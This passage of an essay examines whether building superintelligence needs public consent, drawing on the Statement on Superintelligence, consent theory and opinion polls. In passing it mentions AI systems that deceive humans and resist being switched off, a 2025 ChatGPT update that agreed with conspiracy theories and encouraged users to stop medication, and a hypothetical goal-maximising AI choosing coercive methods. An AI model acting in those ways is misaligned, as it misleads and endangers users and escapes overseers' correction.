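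People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can share this worry about power. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and wants superintelligence banned, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster technological progress.

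Making AI perfectly obedient would probably make this problem worse, because a machine that always does what its owner wants gives its owner more power than one that sometimes fails. But prior consent is a poor remedy. A tenant can sign her lease freely and still be at her landlord's mercy. Voters could likewise approve the development of AGI and still have no control over the companies that built it. Lazar and Pascal recognise that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", and say that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, that investment will determine its agenda. They want deep public oversight and a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

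The tenant needs a law against sudden eviction, and such a law could help her whenever it was passed. If the same is true of AI, the public could let companies build it and restrain them later. Fear of company power is a reason to decide beforehand only if the companies might become too strong to restrain.

### Danger without permission

Torres asks readers to imagine the head of a Toronto fertiliser company announcing a new compound that might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely rush to stop him. Torres points out that the heads of AI companies have made more alarming predictions about their own products and carried on, and calls this "a form of tyranny". Aguirre puts the complaint more mildly in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement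 of a petition against superintelligence: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

Critics can make this argument without proving that AI is dangerous. If company leaders believe that their work might kill people who have not agreed to the risk, they can be blamed for going ahead even if they overestimate the danger. Similarly, a man who fires at a stranger with a gun he believes is loaded has done something terrible, even if the gun is empty.

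For the same reason, the complaint would still hold even if AI turned out to be safe. It would no longer hold only if developers had good reason to know beforehand that AI was safe, because then there would be no risk for anyone to accept or refuse.

However, the fertiliser example does not quite support a vote. Nobody would hold a referendum in North America on whether to allow the compound. The police would close the factory, and Torres thinks a sane society would likewise shut down the AI companies and put their chief executives on trial. The natural response to such a great danger is to forbid it. A vote makes more sense when the risk is small enough, or the benefit large enough, that some people might reasonably say yes.

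Aguirre's own proposals combine the two responses. In *Statement*, on 24 September 2026, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require AI companies to obtain licences before developing their systems and again before releasing them, by guaranteeing that the systems are safe and controllable. This is a form of prior approval, the policy that a technology may not go ahead until a public body has allowed it. A licensing office could deal with the danger, but its officials would judge only whether a system was safe, and people might not want even a safe one. In his 2025 essay, Aguirre asks for much more. He accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build systems more powerful than tools, but says that the decision should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole".

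### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that the work will be safe and that people will stay in control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

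The signatories have little else in common. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Stephen Fry, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, a papal adviser on AI, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement had 32,214 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it shortly after its launch, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015.

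Under the statement, the ban would stay until both conditions were met, so public agreement would be necessary but not sufficient to end it. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still say no, perhaps because people did not want machines to do their jobs or run their governments. The ban would also stay if the public were enthusiastic but scientists remained worried.

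Not every signatory gives the two conditions equal weight. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told the institute that the statement was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that might cause extinction. His description fits the first condition but does not mention the public.

The statement never defines "strong public buy-in". It could mean 51 percent of Americans in an opinion poll, two-thirds of voters in every country, or the absence of large protests. It is also unclear whether buy-in could lapse if people changed their minds. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, which unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed in March 2026, repeats the condition, and the text on *Say No To Reckless AI* leaves it just as vague. A poll the institute released with the original statement found that most Americans favoured waiting, but a poll is only one way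 to measure agreement.

The term "buy-in" also leaves room for abuse, because it is what a manager seeks from staff after settling on a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and signed the statement, remembers colleagues saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because people would otherwise be angry and stop the company from building it. A company could meet a loose standard of buy-in with a good advertising campaign, even if the people it persuaded knew little about the risks and so had not given informed consent.

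### What the companies say about who should decide

Sam Altman once made the critics' complaint himself. In 2016, he ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had recently helped to found OpenAI. He told Tad Friend, who profiled him for The New Yorker in "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny", that OpenAI wanted to let people from "wide swaths of the world" vote for the members of a governance board. If he weren't involved, he explained, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

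No such election has taken place. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, then and now*, answers the remark by asking what happened to the wide swaths of the world. Torres accuses Altman of "outright lying", noting that OpenAI's board includes a retired general, a former technology chief of Facebook and the heads of Quora and the Gates Foundation. The accusation seems too strong, since a person can sincerely announce a plan and later drop it. But outsiders still have no vote, although Altman understood why they would want one.

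Sam Altman has continued to say that other people should decide. When an interviewer asked him who should, he replied, "Society should," according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. He imagined representatives of governments and trusted international institutions writing a document that set out what AI systems should and should not do. In 2026 he told leaders at the G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance Instead of Ceding Responsibilities*). That July, he proposed an American-led international forum that could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

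Other companies have made similar appeals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Three days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs had asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei said that managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that democratic processes and accountable governments must shape them. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower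 pace.

These statements go well beyond what most industries say about themselves, and mandatory rules would constrain the companies. But a government can set strict rules for a technology while assuming that it will be built. A supporter of the necessity claim would want Altman and Amodei to say that their companies would stop if the public voted against superintelligence, and neither man told the Security Council that.

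### Would a ban need a world authority?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump administration on AI, thought the Statement on Superintelligence was counterproductive. He objected that the signatories had not said how they would enforce it. By Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. He thought that coordination strong enough to stop everyone would require a world body with "essentially unchecked power", which would be worse. He said that such a policy, if the signatories spelled it out, "would not feel nice to sign".

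Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for a permanent ban. He was troubled by a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. One possible reason to speak out only against the milder-sounding temporary ban is that inspectors could enforce a permanent ban by looking for forbidden projects, while a temporary ban also needs somebody to find out whether superintelligence can be made safe. An organisation with the sole right to do that research might end up with superintelligence to itself.

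Several signatories and sympathisers replied. The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating a goal before agreeing on a plan, arguing that people who learn that many others share their concern can then work out the details together. He also questioned whether enforcement would have to look as Ball imagined, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls to ban child labour, whose supporters did not first define "child" or "labour". Kokotajlo was surprised by Ball's reaction, because he had imagined that the "until" clause was a compromise meant to appeal to people like Ball. He agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy and that much work remained.

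Tegmark's comparison is a good defence of signing a vague statement, but it does less to answer Ball's worry about enforcement. Ball pointed out that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. A country could protect its own children by taking them out of its mills, whatever happened abroad, but if it banned superintelligence it would still be in danger if somebody built it elsewhere.

Aguirre offers a plan for enforcement. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could track the chips and cap the computing power that anyone uses to train or run a model. International agreements could follow, as they did for nuclear weapons. A body that counted chips would need intrusive powers, but it would not need to govern the world or build any AI itself. Altman's proposed forum would also have some authority over laboratories in many countries,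 so Ball's dilemma applies to his proposal as well as to a ban.

Zvi Mowshowitz also replied that the statement's fiercest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so by their own account a ban would barely affect current work. That argument was more reassuring in October 2025 than it is now. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies have signed.

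Ball's objection should worry anyone who opposes AI companies because of their unchecked power, since a world body that nobody could vote out might be just as bad. The objection is weaker against the other reasons for the necessity claim. If people have a right not to be endangered without their agreement, a company is not entitled to violate that right just because it is hard to protect everywhere, just as nobody is entitled to break into a house because the police can't prevent every burglary.

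### A country that waits could fall behind

If China built superintelligence during the two years Americans spent deciding whether they wanted it, Americans would live with a superintelligence they had not agreed to and did not control. President Trump made a version of this argument at the UN on 22 September 2026, when he rejected any global attempt to regulate AI and said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

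*Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, because they do not yet exist. But two months later, Altman told the Security Council that he did not believe OpenAI was locked in a race that would force it into rash decisions. If he is right, competition is not a good reason for OpenAI to refuse to wait.

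Aguirre thinks the argument is based on a mistake. Countries race for AGI because they expect the winner to control it, as the United States controlled the first atomic bombs. He expects that nobody will control it, so an American victory would protect Americans no better than a Chinese one. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, made the same point and added that rivals can agree when both see the danger. He cited the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

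Whether Aguirre is right depends on which danger is greater. It makes little difference who builds superintelligence first if it would escape anyone's control. But if its makers could control it, it matters a great deal whether they answer to an elected government or to the Chinese Communist Party, and delay could be very harmful. Nobody can be sure which is true, so it would be unwise to dismiss the fear of losing the race.

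But a rival's progress is mainly a reason to vote yes. A government could make that case to the public, and voters might well prefer taking the risk themselves to leaving it to China. A rival's progress is a reason not to hold a vote only if there is no time for one. A country that leads "by a lot" can probably spare the six months or so that Cambridge took to decide about recombinant DNA. A country with a lead of a few weeks could not, though it could still try to negotiate with its rival.

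The argument also does not address people outside the race. Norwegians and Kenyans, for example, will face the consequences whoever wins, even though the winner will not have consulted them.

### Have elected governments already agreed?

Defenders of AI companies can also say that the public has already decided through the people it elected. American voters chose a president and a Congress who know what the companies are doing and could outlaw it, but have not. In a free country, people may do what the law does not forbid.

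This is a more serious argument than the claim that people consent by using chatbots, because Congress, unlike a chatbot's users, has the power to say no. President Trump, who was elected, has also openly supported the technology's development. He told the UN that he would not "stifle growth of anything that's going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and a week later he signed an accord with the companies that left their standards voluntary. His support answers critics who object only that nobody with a democratic mandate approved of the development.

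Congress's position is harder to interpret because its leaders disagree about whether to act, and a legislature that cannot agree has not made a choice. If a parish council argues all year about whether to fell a dangerous tree, the tree stays up, but it would be odd to say the council had decided to keep it. Lazar and Pascal describe the present course as a choice people are making "passively, by default", and want an explicit one instead. They would accept a decision by elected representatives, so an open debate in Congress followed by a vote to allow AGI might satisfy them, at least as far as Americans are concerned.

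Silence in Washington cannot count as the agreement of other governments or their citizens. American politicians answer to American voters, who make up about 4 percent of the people superintelligence would affect. Some other governments have already asked for limits. Aguirre notes that in the same week that Trump spoke, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI.

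## Can a whole society give consent?

If Congress held a long, open debate on superintelligence and then voted to allow it, Americans who had opposed it would be in the position of a patient whose relatives had outvoted her about an operation. According to the impossibility claim, any procedure for obtaining a society's consent will leave some people in that position, so the result is never really consent.

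The best-known argument for this is a dilemma about vetoes that Sven Ove Hansson set out in 2006, when he argued that engineers and planners were wrong to borrow informed consent from medicine. When a patient refuses an operation, only that patient goes without it. But suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town of 50,000 people. If every resident has a veto, one refusal stops the plant for everyone. If residents have no veto, some will live beside the plant even though they said no.

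### A veto for eight billion people

If each of the world's eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing transformative AI, eight people would refuse on average. The chance that nobody would refuse is 0.999999999 raised to the power of eight billion, or about 0.03 percent. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to fall to about one in 11.5 billion.

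This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they follow the same news and listen to one another, so they might be unanimous more often than it suggests. Even so, a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing is far too low. If 99 percent of the world said yes, 80 million people would still say no. Anyone with a veto would also have a reason to pretend to object until somebody paid them to stop.

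A veto can also harm people who wanted the project. If one person blocks an AI system that would have cured a disease, patients lose a treatment they would gladly have accepted, without being asked for their consent. Defenders of the veto can reply that failing to help someone is usually less serious than endangering them. For example, a man may not take a stranger's kidney, even though he may refuse to donate his own. This reply supports a veto over projects that put lives at risk, but not over projects that someone merely dislikes.

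Jukka Varelius, a philosopher who answered Hansson, tries to account for this difference. He thinks vetoes are sometimes appropriate in collective decisions, and that where they aren't, people should have power in proportion to what they have at stake. On this view, even an owner's veto has limits. Someone who owns a field that means nothing to them could hardly forbid its use if other people needed it to survive.

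Varelius's proposal works well when some people have much more to lose than others. An illustrator who might lose some work to AI would have some say, and a person whom it might kill would have far more. But superintelligence might kill everyone, so everyone would have the strongest possible claim to refuse. People dying of diseases that AI might cure would have an equally strong claim in favour of development. If everyone whose life was at stake had a veto, some could veto development and others could veto a ban.

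A majority vote avoids the deadlock, but it serves a different purpose from a patient's veto. Some defenders of democracy argue that large numbers of voters are likely to judge well collectively. Medicine does not assume that a patient will judge well. *Informed Consent* points out that one non-expert can overrule many physicians. She can do so even if all the physicians are right, because the body is hers. So an AI company that won a referendum might have good evidence that its plans were sensible, but it would not have the kind of permission a patient gives a surgeon by signing a consent form.

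### Agreeing to a finished plan

Hansson thought the most important objection was that informed consent focuses on whether people accept a proposal somebody else has already prepared, when in a democracy they should also help decide what the proposals are.

Medicine can mostly do without that step because patients and doctors want the same thing. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, contrasts this with the dispute over masts for 3G mobile phones. Opponents thought the existing network was good enough and called the new masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". They objected to the technology's purpose as well as its risks, so a consent form that listed only the risks would not have covered their objection to its purpose. Asveld also thinks technological risks are usually less certain than medical ones, since doctors test a new drug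 under controlled conditions and prescribe it for narrow uses. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to treatment, but should give each individual less power to decide the outcome.

The choice of proposals matters in a vote on AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he thought that if everyone in the world agreed with him, people would build narrow systems to solve particular problems, such as curing specific diseases, and would not build general superintelligence. He may be too optimistic in expecting narrow systems to supply all the economic benefits. But a ballot with only a yes or no vote on superintelligence would leave out his option, and a voter who wanted the cures might vote yes without wanting the other things superintelligence would bring.

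### The comparison with geoengineering

Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest comparison to superhuman AI, because it could greatly affect almost everyone on Earth. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers whether explicit, implied or hypothetical consent could make it legitimate. Explicit consent faces Hansson's problem, and some of the people affected cannot give it because they have not been born yet. Implied consent, in Wong's sense, is inferred from what people have accepted elsewhere. For example, people who drive accept some risk of death, so perhaps they would accept any technology that was no more dangerous. This requires a common measure of danger, which is hard to find when nobody knows the probabilities. It also lets the experts who do the measuring decide on everyone else's behalf. Hypothetical consent requires some agreement about what a reasonable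 person would want, which people with different ideas of a good society may not reach.

Wong does not conclude that consent to geoengineering is impossible. Wong argues that people who insist on explicit consent usually assume a participatory kind of democracy, in which a decision is legitimate only if the people subject to it have taken part. Someone content to let elected representatives decide may require much less. So whether consent is impossible depends partly on what one thinks democracy requires.

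This is a good answer to the question of who has the right to decide. Wong deliberately leaves a second question mostly aside: whether exposing people to serious danger without their agreement wrongs them. The fear of extinction makes that question more pressing for AI. A properly elected parliament may have every right to tax people who voted against it, but its right to risk their lives is much less obvious.

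Häggström abandons the medical standard of consent for transformative AI projects but still demands elections centred on AI risk, with voters who understand the subject. That would be hard to achieve. Parties would have to take clearly different positions on AI to give voters a choice. Even then, a party could win because of its other policies, such as its plans for hospitals.

### Can anyone be informed about superintelligence?

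Voters cannot understand the subject if nobody can explain it to them. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy gives a short proof that no person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the machine, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

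Knowing the machine's goal would not be enough for consent either. Yampolskiy (2013) imagines a machine whose goal is to make everyone happy. It might choose whichever was quickest or cheapest out of a daily cocktail of cocaine and Ecstasy, forced lobotomies, or surgery to fix a smile on every face. People who had voted for that goal would not have agreed to any of these methods.

An AI system might not be able to explain its decisions beforehand. Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a system weighs a hundred facts about an applicant before turning them down. A list of all hundred, with their weights, would be of little use to the applicant. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important would be easy to follow but leave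 out the other ninety-eight.

If Yampolskiy is right, it seems that no one could give informed consent to superintelligence, even on their own behalf. That would be a stronger result than Hansson's, whose argument concerns groups.

But consent does not require such detailed predictions. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. A patient cannot follow every cut a surgeon makes, but she can know what the operation is for and how often people die of it. *Unpredictability of AI* accepts that people might predict a superintelligence's overall results with some statistical confidence. Voters would need a decent estimate of how likely those results are to be terrible, but Häggström points out that no reliable estimates of this kind exist for the release of new AI models.

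Volunteers in drug trials also face unknown dangers, but researchers usually limit the danger somewhat by testing the drug on animals first, starting with small doses and stopping if people fall ill. People who accepted superintelligence would be accepting a danger with no known limit. They could do so knowingly, since "nobody can tell you how likely this is to kill you" is easy to understand. But developers could not then claim that the public had judged the risk small enough.

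Some of the public's ignorance is avoidable, though. Lazar argues that citizens can authorise the use of power without understanding every detail of how it works. But they need to be able to find out who is making the decisions, under what rules and on what evidence. Lazar complains that OpenAI would not reveal what data it had used to train GPT-4, or how large the model was. OpenAI could have published both facts. A company could also publish its reasons for building a more powerful model, and its evidence about the dangers, even if nobody could predict what the model would do.

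### When refusing is not a real option

Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that people give digital platforms authority over themselves by accepting the terms and conditions. First, one person's agreement has downsides for others, because a company can use her data to draw conclusions about people who never agreed, and she has no authority to accept those downsides for them. Second, anyone who refuses has to give up so much of modern life that refusing is not a reasonable alternative.

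In a vote on superintelligence, someone who votes yes accepts the danger for her neighbours as well as herself. Neighbours who vote no cannot escape that danger whatever they do, whereas people who dislike digital platforms can stop using them, though this is very inconvenient.

Lazar's second condition is too strict if we take it literally. A woman with an aggressive cancer may have no reasonable alternative to chemotherapy, yet her consent to it is valid. It seems to matter who took the alternatives away, and her doctors did not give her the cancer. Suppose instead that a builder digs under a family's house until it starts to tilt, and then asks them to agree to an expensive repair. They will probably say yes, and the repair should go ahead, but the builder cannot use their agreement to excuse the digging.

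The difference matters when a government tells voters that they must accept superintelligence because a rival country will otherwise build it first. If the rival would have tried to build it anyway, the voters are like the cancer patient, who can validly choose the lesser danger. If companies in their own country started the race, the voters are more like the family in the tilting house, and their consent might justify staying in the race but not having started it.

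### Who counts as the public?

Hansson also objected that planners cannot say precisely whose consent a large project needs. Many democratic theorists would answer with the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.

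In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle includes many more people than it first appears to. Suppose a county is choosing which of two valleys to flood for a reservoir, and only the people who will be affected may vote. Officials can't list the voters until they know which valley the county will flood, which is what the vote is supposed to decide. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For many decisions, that could mean almost everyone in the world.

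*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then can't show where one electorate should end and another begin, which was its original purpose. This problem is serious for decisions about reservoirs, but less serious for superintelligence, where a worldwide electorate is sensible because the technology might kill everyone.

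Another objection is that affecting people does not always wrong them. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the case for global democracy does not explain clearly enough what the wrong is. For example, a baker who takes a rival's customers does not wrong the rival, but a baker whose oven might burn down the street may wrong the neighbours. So foreigners have a strong claim to a say over a technology that risks extinction, and a weaker claim over one that might lower their wages.

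In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that national electorates made sense when people mostly affected their neighbours. It was reasonable then for neighbours to vote together and leave distant strangers out. Governments and companies now regularly affect people on the other side of the world, so Goodin thinks living nearby is a poor test of who should vote.

A national vote would therefore do more to legitimise a ban on superintelligence than to legitimise building it. The owner of a flat can refuse to keep explosives in it without consulting anyone, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of her neighbours. Similarly, American voters could forbid American companies to build superintelligence. Foreigners might regret the lost benefits, but the decision would not endanger them. If Americans voted to allow it, they would be accepting a risk for people who had no vote, including Häggström,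 who works in Sweden.

A worldwide referendum would give those people a vote, but Goodin's argument suggests that equal votes might be unfair. They are fair in ordinary elections because representatives decide many matters, and people who have little at stake in one usually have more at stake in another. On a single issue, some people may have more at stake than others. Officials could weight votes to reflect this, but if they asked people how much they stood to gain or lose, many would exaggerate.

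Goodin would prefer voters around the world to elect representatives to handle a wide range of cross-border matters, but not local ones. This body would be rather like the world authority that Dean Ball feared, although voters could remove the people who ran it.

### Substitutes for consent

A patient's consent is specific, informed, voluntary and revocable, and only the patient can give it. Any procedure that binds people who disagree fails that last condition, though it may still meet some of the others.

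Consent given through representatives can still be partly informed. Members of a parliament have more time than most voters to study AI, and they can hear things that companies will not publish. Lazar suggests that armed forces could explain their use of AI to representatives behind closed doors, and AI companies could do the same for unreleased models. Voters can also remove their representatives at the next election, so consent is partly revocable.

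But a vote for a senator is also a vote about taxes and abortion, so it hardly counts as specific consent to AI. An election fought mainly over AI, as Häggström wants, would give more specific consent, but it would weaken Goodin's reason for giving everyone an equal vote. Wong discusses a proposal to settle geoengineering through legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights, but no existing parliament represents everyone whom superintelligence might kill.

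A referendum is much more specific, because people answer one question and nobody has to guess what they would have said. But many voters will know little about the subject, and they can't change the question or attach conditions to their answer. Hansson's complaint about finished proposals is especially relevant here. In 1978, Austrians could vote to open their nuclear power station or let it go to waste, but they could not go back and choose a different source of power. They could have reversed their decision later only if somebody had organised another vote.

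Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn and to ask for changes. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" to decide how companies may use people's data. Members would hear from companies, regulators and independent experts. They could then accept a proposal, refuse it, or accept it with conditions. After a refusal, the company would have to revise its proposal and face another assembly. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support, and calling a new assembly whenever the technology or the law changes. In one of their hypothetical cases, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on old photographs because the people who uploaded them could not have foreseen that use.

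An assembly of this kind would keep several features of medical consent, since its decision would be specific, informed and open to revision. But almost nobody would have actually consented. A world assembly of 100 people would have one member for every 80 million people, and Norway would have only about a one-in-fourteen chance of having a member. The assembly could show what other people might have said if they had heard the same evidence. That is hypothetical consent, though it is better supported than a philosopher's guess. Governments are also often free to ignore an assembly's recommendations, so it might not have the veto that medical consent gives a patient.

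Continuing consent lets people change their minds. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that consent to be governed has to last as long as the government does, and that something similar should hold for AI. They want members of the public to be able to report problems with an AI system after its release, so that somebody can look for patterns and act on them. Vaccine regulators already collect reports this way. Reports to an American database helped show that heart inflammation after covid vaccination was mostly a risk for younger men.

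Something like a withdrawal of consent happened informally in April 2025, after OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. The complaints worked only because the company chose to listen. For consent to be revocable, somebody acting for the public has to be able to switch a system off even if its owner objects.

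The public also has to know that the system exists. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks a hundred residents to serve as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, nobody can check whether that person is authorised to give the order, and the townspeople can't dismiss constables they don't know about. Similarly, people couldn't withdraw their consent to a powerful AI system that a company was using in secret.

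Continuing consent works for harms that people survive and can report, but not after humans have lost control of a superintelligence. The nearest substitute would be for a legislature to give permission in small steps, with a new decision before each more powerful system and an expiry date on every permission. Development would then stop if the legislature could not agree, whereas companies can currently continue while Congress argues.

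## What do people say when they are asked?

The Future of Life Institute released an opinion poll with its Statement on Superintelligence. In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity for its approval, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had asked 2,000 adults in the United States. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the pollster Bryson Gillette, states that the firm surveyed them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted their answers to match the national population. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

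Respondents read a short description of "superhuman AI", the pollster's term for superintelligence. They read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, that supporters expect immense benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. These two groups make up the 64 percent that the institute publicised.

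Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", but about 11 percent would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which is roughly how companies develop AI now. Counting both groups gives a fairer estimate of support for the present course: 16 percent, still only a quarter of the number who wanted to wait or stop. Another 16 percent gave answers that the pollster classed as ambiguous. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) therefore stretches the result by treating the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo, as does Max Tegmark's later claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

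The poll supports the statement's condition about safety better than its condition about public agreement. The 34 percent who would wait set a condition about safety but none about public agreement. When the pollster asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest, and the companies came fourth. Many of the people who wanted a delay may have been happy for experts to end it.

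Many respondents also backed policies that are hard to combine. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64 percent support, and regulating AI like software, which companies normally release without anyone's permission, had even more. At least 28 percent must therefore have supported both. Respondents answer survey questions one at a time, so they don't have to reconcile their answers the way a legislator drafting a bill would.

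Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72 percent wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. The test partly measured whether people knew that AI systems can deceive humans and resist being switched off, which gave an advantage to anyone who had read about the dangers. The gap therefore may not mean that people turn against superhuman AI as they learn more. Among respondents who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development.

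### American opinion in 2026

Organisations that are not campaigning for a ban have found similar unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

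In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

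But few Americans seem to want AI research to end. Respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* wanted to slow development but not stop it. That is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which 30 percent of respondents said "never" but most did not.

Opinion about AI in general is more evenly divided. In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI (quoted in TechSpot's *Pew survey*). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is rising among young adults.

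Some of this alarm may fade. Several of the polls took place in or soon after September 2026, when Evan Hubinger and others in the industry were warning that AI could kill everyone. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) connects those warnings with a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. In the 2025 poll, only about half of Americans said that they thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency. People who first consider human extinction when a pollster calls during a week of frightening headlines might answer differently a few months later.

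Opinions about particular uses of AI are probably firmer, because people can picture them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI taking on tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Yet for most tasks, many people found AI acceptable if a human reviewed the work. Translating for patients was the most popular task, and deciding insurance claims was the least popular. A single yes-or-no answer about AI would leave out most of this information.

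### Opinion outside the United States

Australians have become warier too. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64 percent said the potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits to society, up from 52 percent in 2024. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found only 46 percent, even though the campaign wants stricter rules. The campaign describes this as what "most" Australians think. The Lowy Institute offered two answers, which may explain some of the difference by pushing undecided people to pick a side.

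In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked Australians by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years. One in four thought so, up from one in five in 2023, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). That is far below the two-thirds of Americans who saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026. Australians may be less worried, but they also answered a year earlier, and their question covered only the next twenty years.

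People in parts of Asia are much more positive about AI. In 2024 Ipsos, another polling company, asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent agreed, and in Indonesia 80 percent did, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in China and Indonesia include too many educated city-dwellers. People can also like AI products and still dread superintelligence. Even so, Aguirre was too quick to treat the views of 2,000 Americans as those of humanity.

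### How much the wording matters

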